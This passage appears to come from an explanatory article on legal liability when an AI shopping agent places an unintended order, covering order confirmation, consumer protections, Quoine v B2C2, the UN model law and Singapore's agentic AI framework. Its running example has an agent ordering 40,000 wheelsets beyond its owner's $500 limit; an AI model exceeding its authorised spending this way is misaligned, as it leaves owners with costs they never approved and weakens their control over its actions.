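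| The owner had set a $500 limit, which the wholesaler didn't know about | Probably | The owner, who may have a claim against the developer if a promised software limit failed |
| The wholesaler's system received the limit with the order | Probably not | The wholesaler |
| The agent ordered 40,000 wheelsets | Perhaps not | Uncertain if only software handled the order |
| The owner clicked "yes" on a summary of the order | Almost certainly | The owner |

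As the last row shows, confirming an order makes it harder to argue afterwards that the order was a mistake, even if the person approved it carelessly. People approve most of what an agent puts in front of them, often with little thought, so confirmation may protect the seller more than the person who confirms.

The owner therefore has to pay the wholesaler first and then look for somebody to share the cost. The wholesaler may accept returns for a fee. Recovering money from the agent's developer would be harder, because its terms of service will probably limit what it owes, and US courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract. If the shop were in California, AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the developer could still argue that the instruction was too broad. The draft SAFE AI Act might not help either, because it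 covers harm to third parties. The owner is the agent's user, and the wholesaler has been paid.

Consumers can have more protection. In the EU, they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which would cover many unwanted orders, whether a person or an AI agent placed them. US law limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised bank transfers, but it defines these as transfers started by a *person* other than the consumer, without actual authority. It is an open question whether a transfer made by an agent that went beyond its instructions can fit that definition.

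### When both sides are software

The order for 40,000 wheelsets is hardest to resolve if the wholesaler's system accepted it automatically. The owner would have to show that the wholesaler had reason to suspect a mistake, even though nobody there saw the order until later.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades made by computer programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The court ruled for the trader who had profited. Because the program did only what its programmer had written, the majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed up to the time of the trades, and found that the programmer had not known of a mistake. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have recognised a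 fundamental error.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to an AI agent, because no programmer chose to order wheelsets. A court could examine the owner who wrote the mandate or the company that trained the model, but neither had any belief about this order. The dissent's question is easier to apply, because it depends only on how a sensible person would judge the facts of the deal.

The UN's commission on trade law proposed a comparable rule in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. This rule would probably release the owner from 40,000 wheelsets but not from 40. Like UETA, the Model Law has legal force only where legislators enact it.

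Evidence will matter as much as legal doctrine. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the large arbitration organisation AAA-ICDR, describes the problem of disputes where nobody can explain what an agent agreed to, on whose authority or under which jurisdiction. Companies are building technical standards that could help. One of these, AP2, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists, can attach to a purchase a signed record of what the user authorised. If the bicycle shop's order included such a record of its $500 limit, the wholesaler would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the limit.

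### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deploying it, decide who is accountable for it, and set checkpoints that require human approval, especially for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that reviewers may come to trust an agent too much, and recommends checking whether human oversight is working.

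A shop that followed this advice would have capped the agent's spending and required approval for large orders. But the framework is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring it, and a customer can't sue for that alone. A court could still use the framework as evidence of what a careful business does, which might matter in a negligence case over harm caused by an agent's unconfirmed action.
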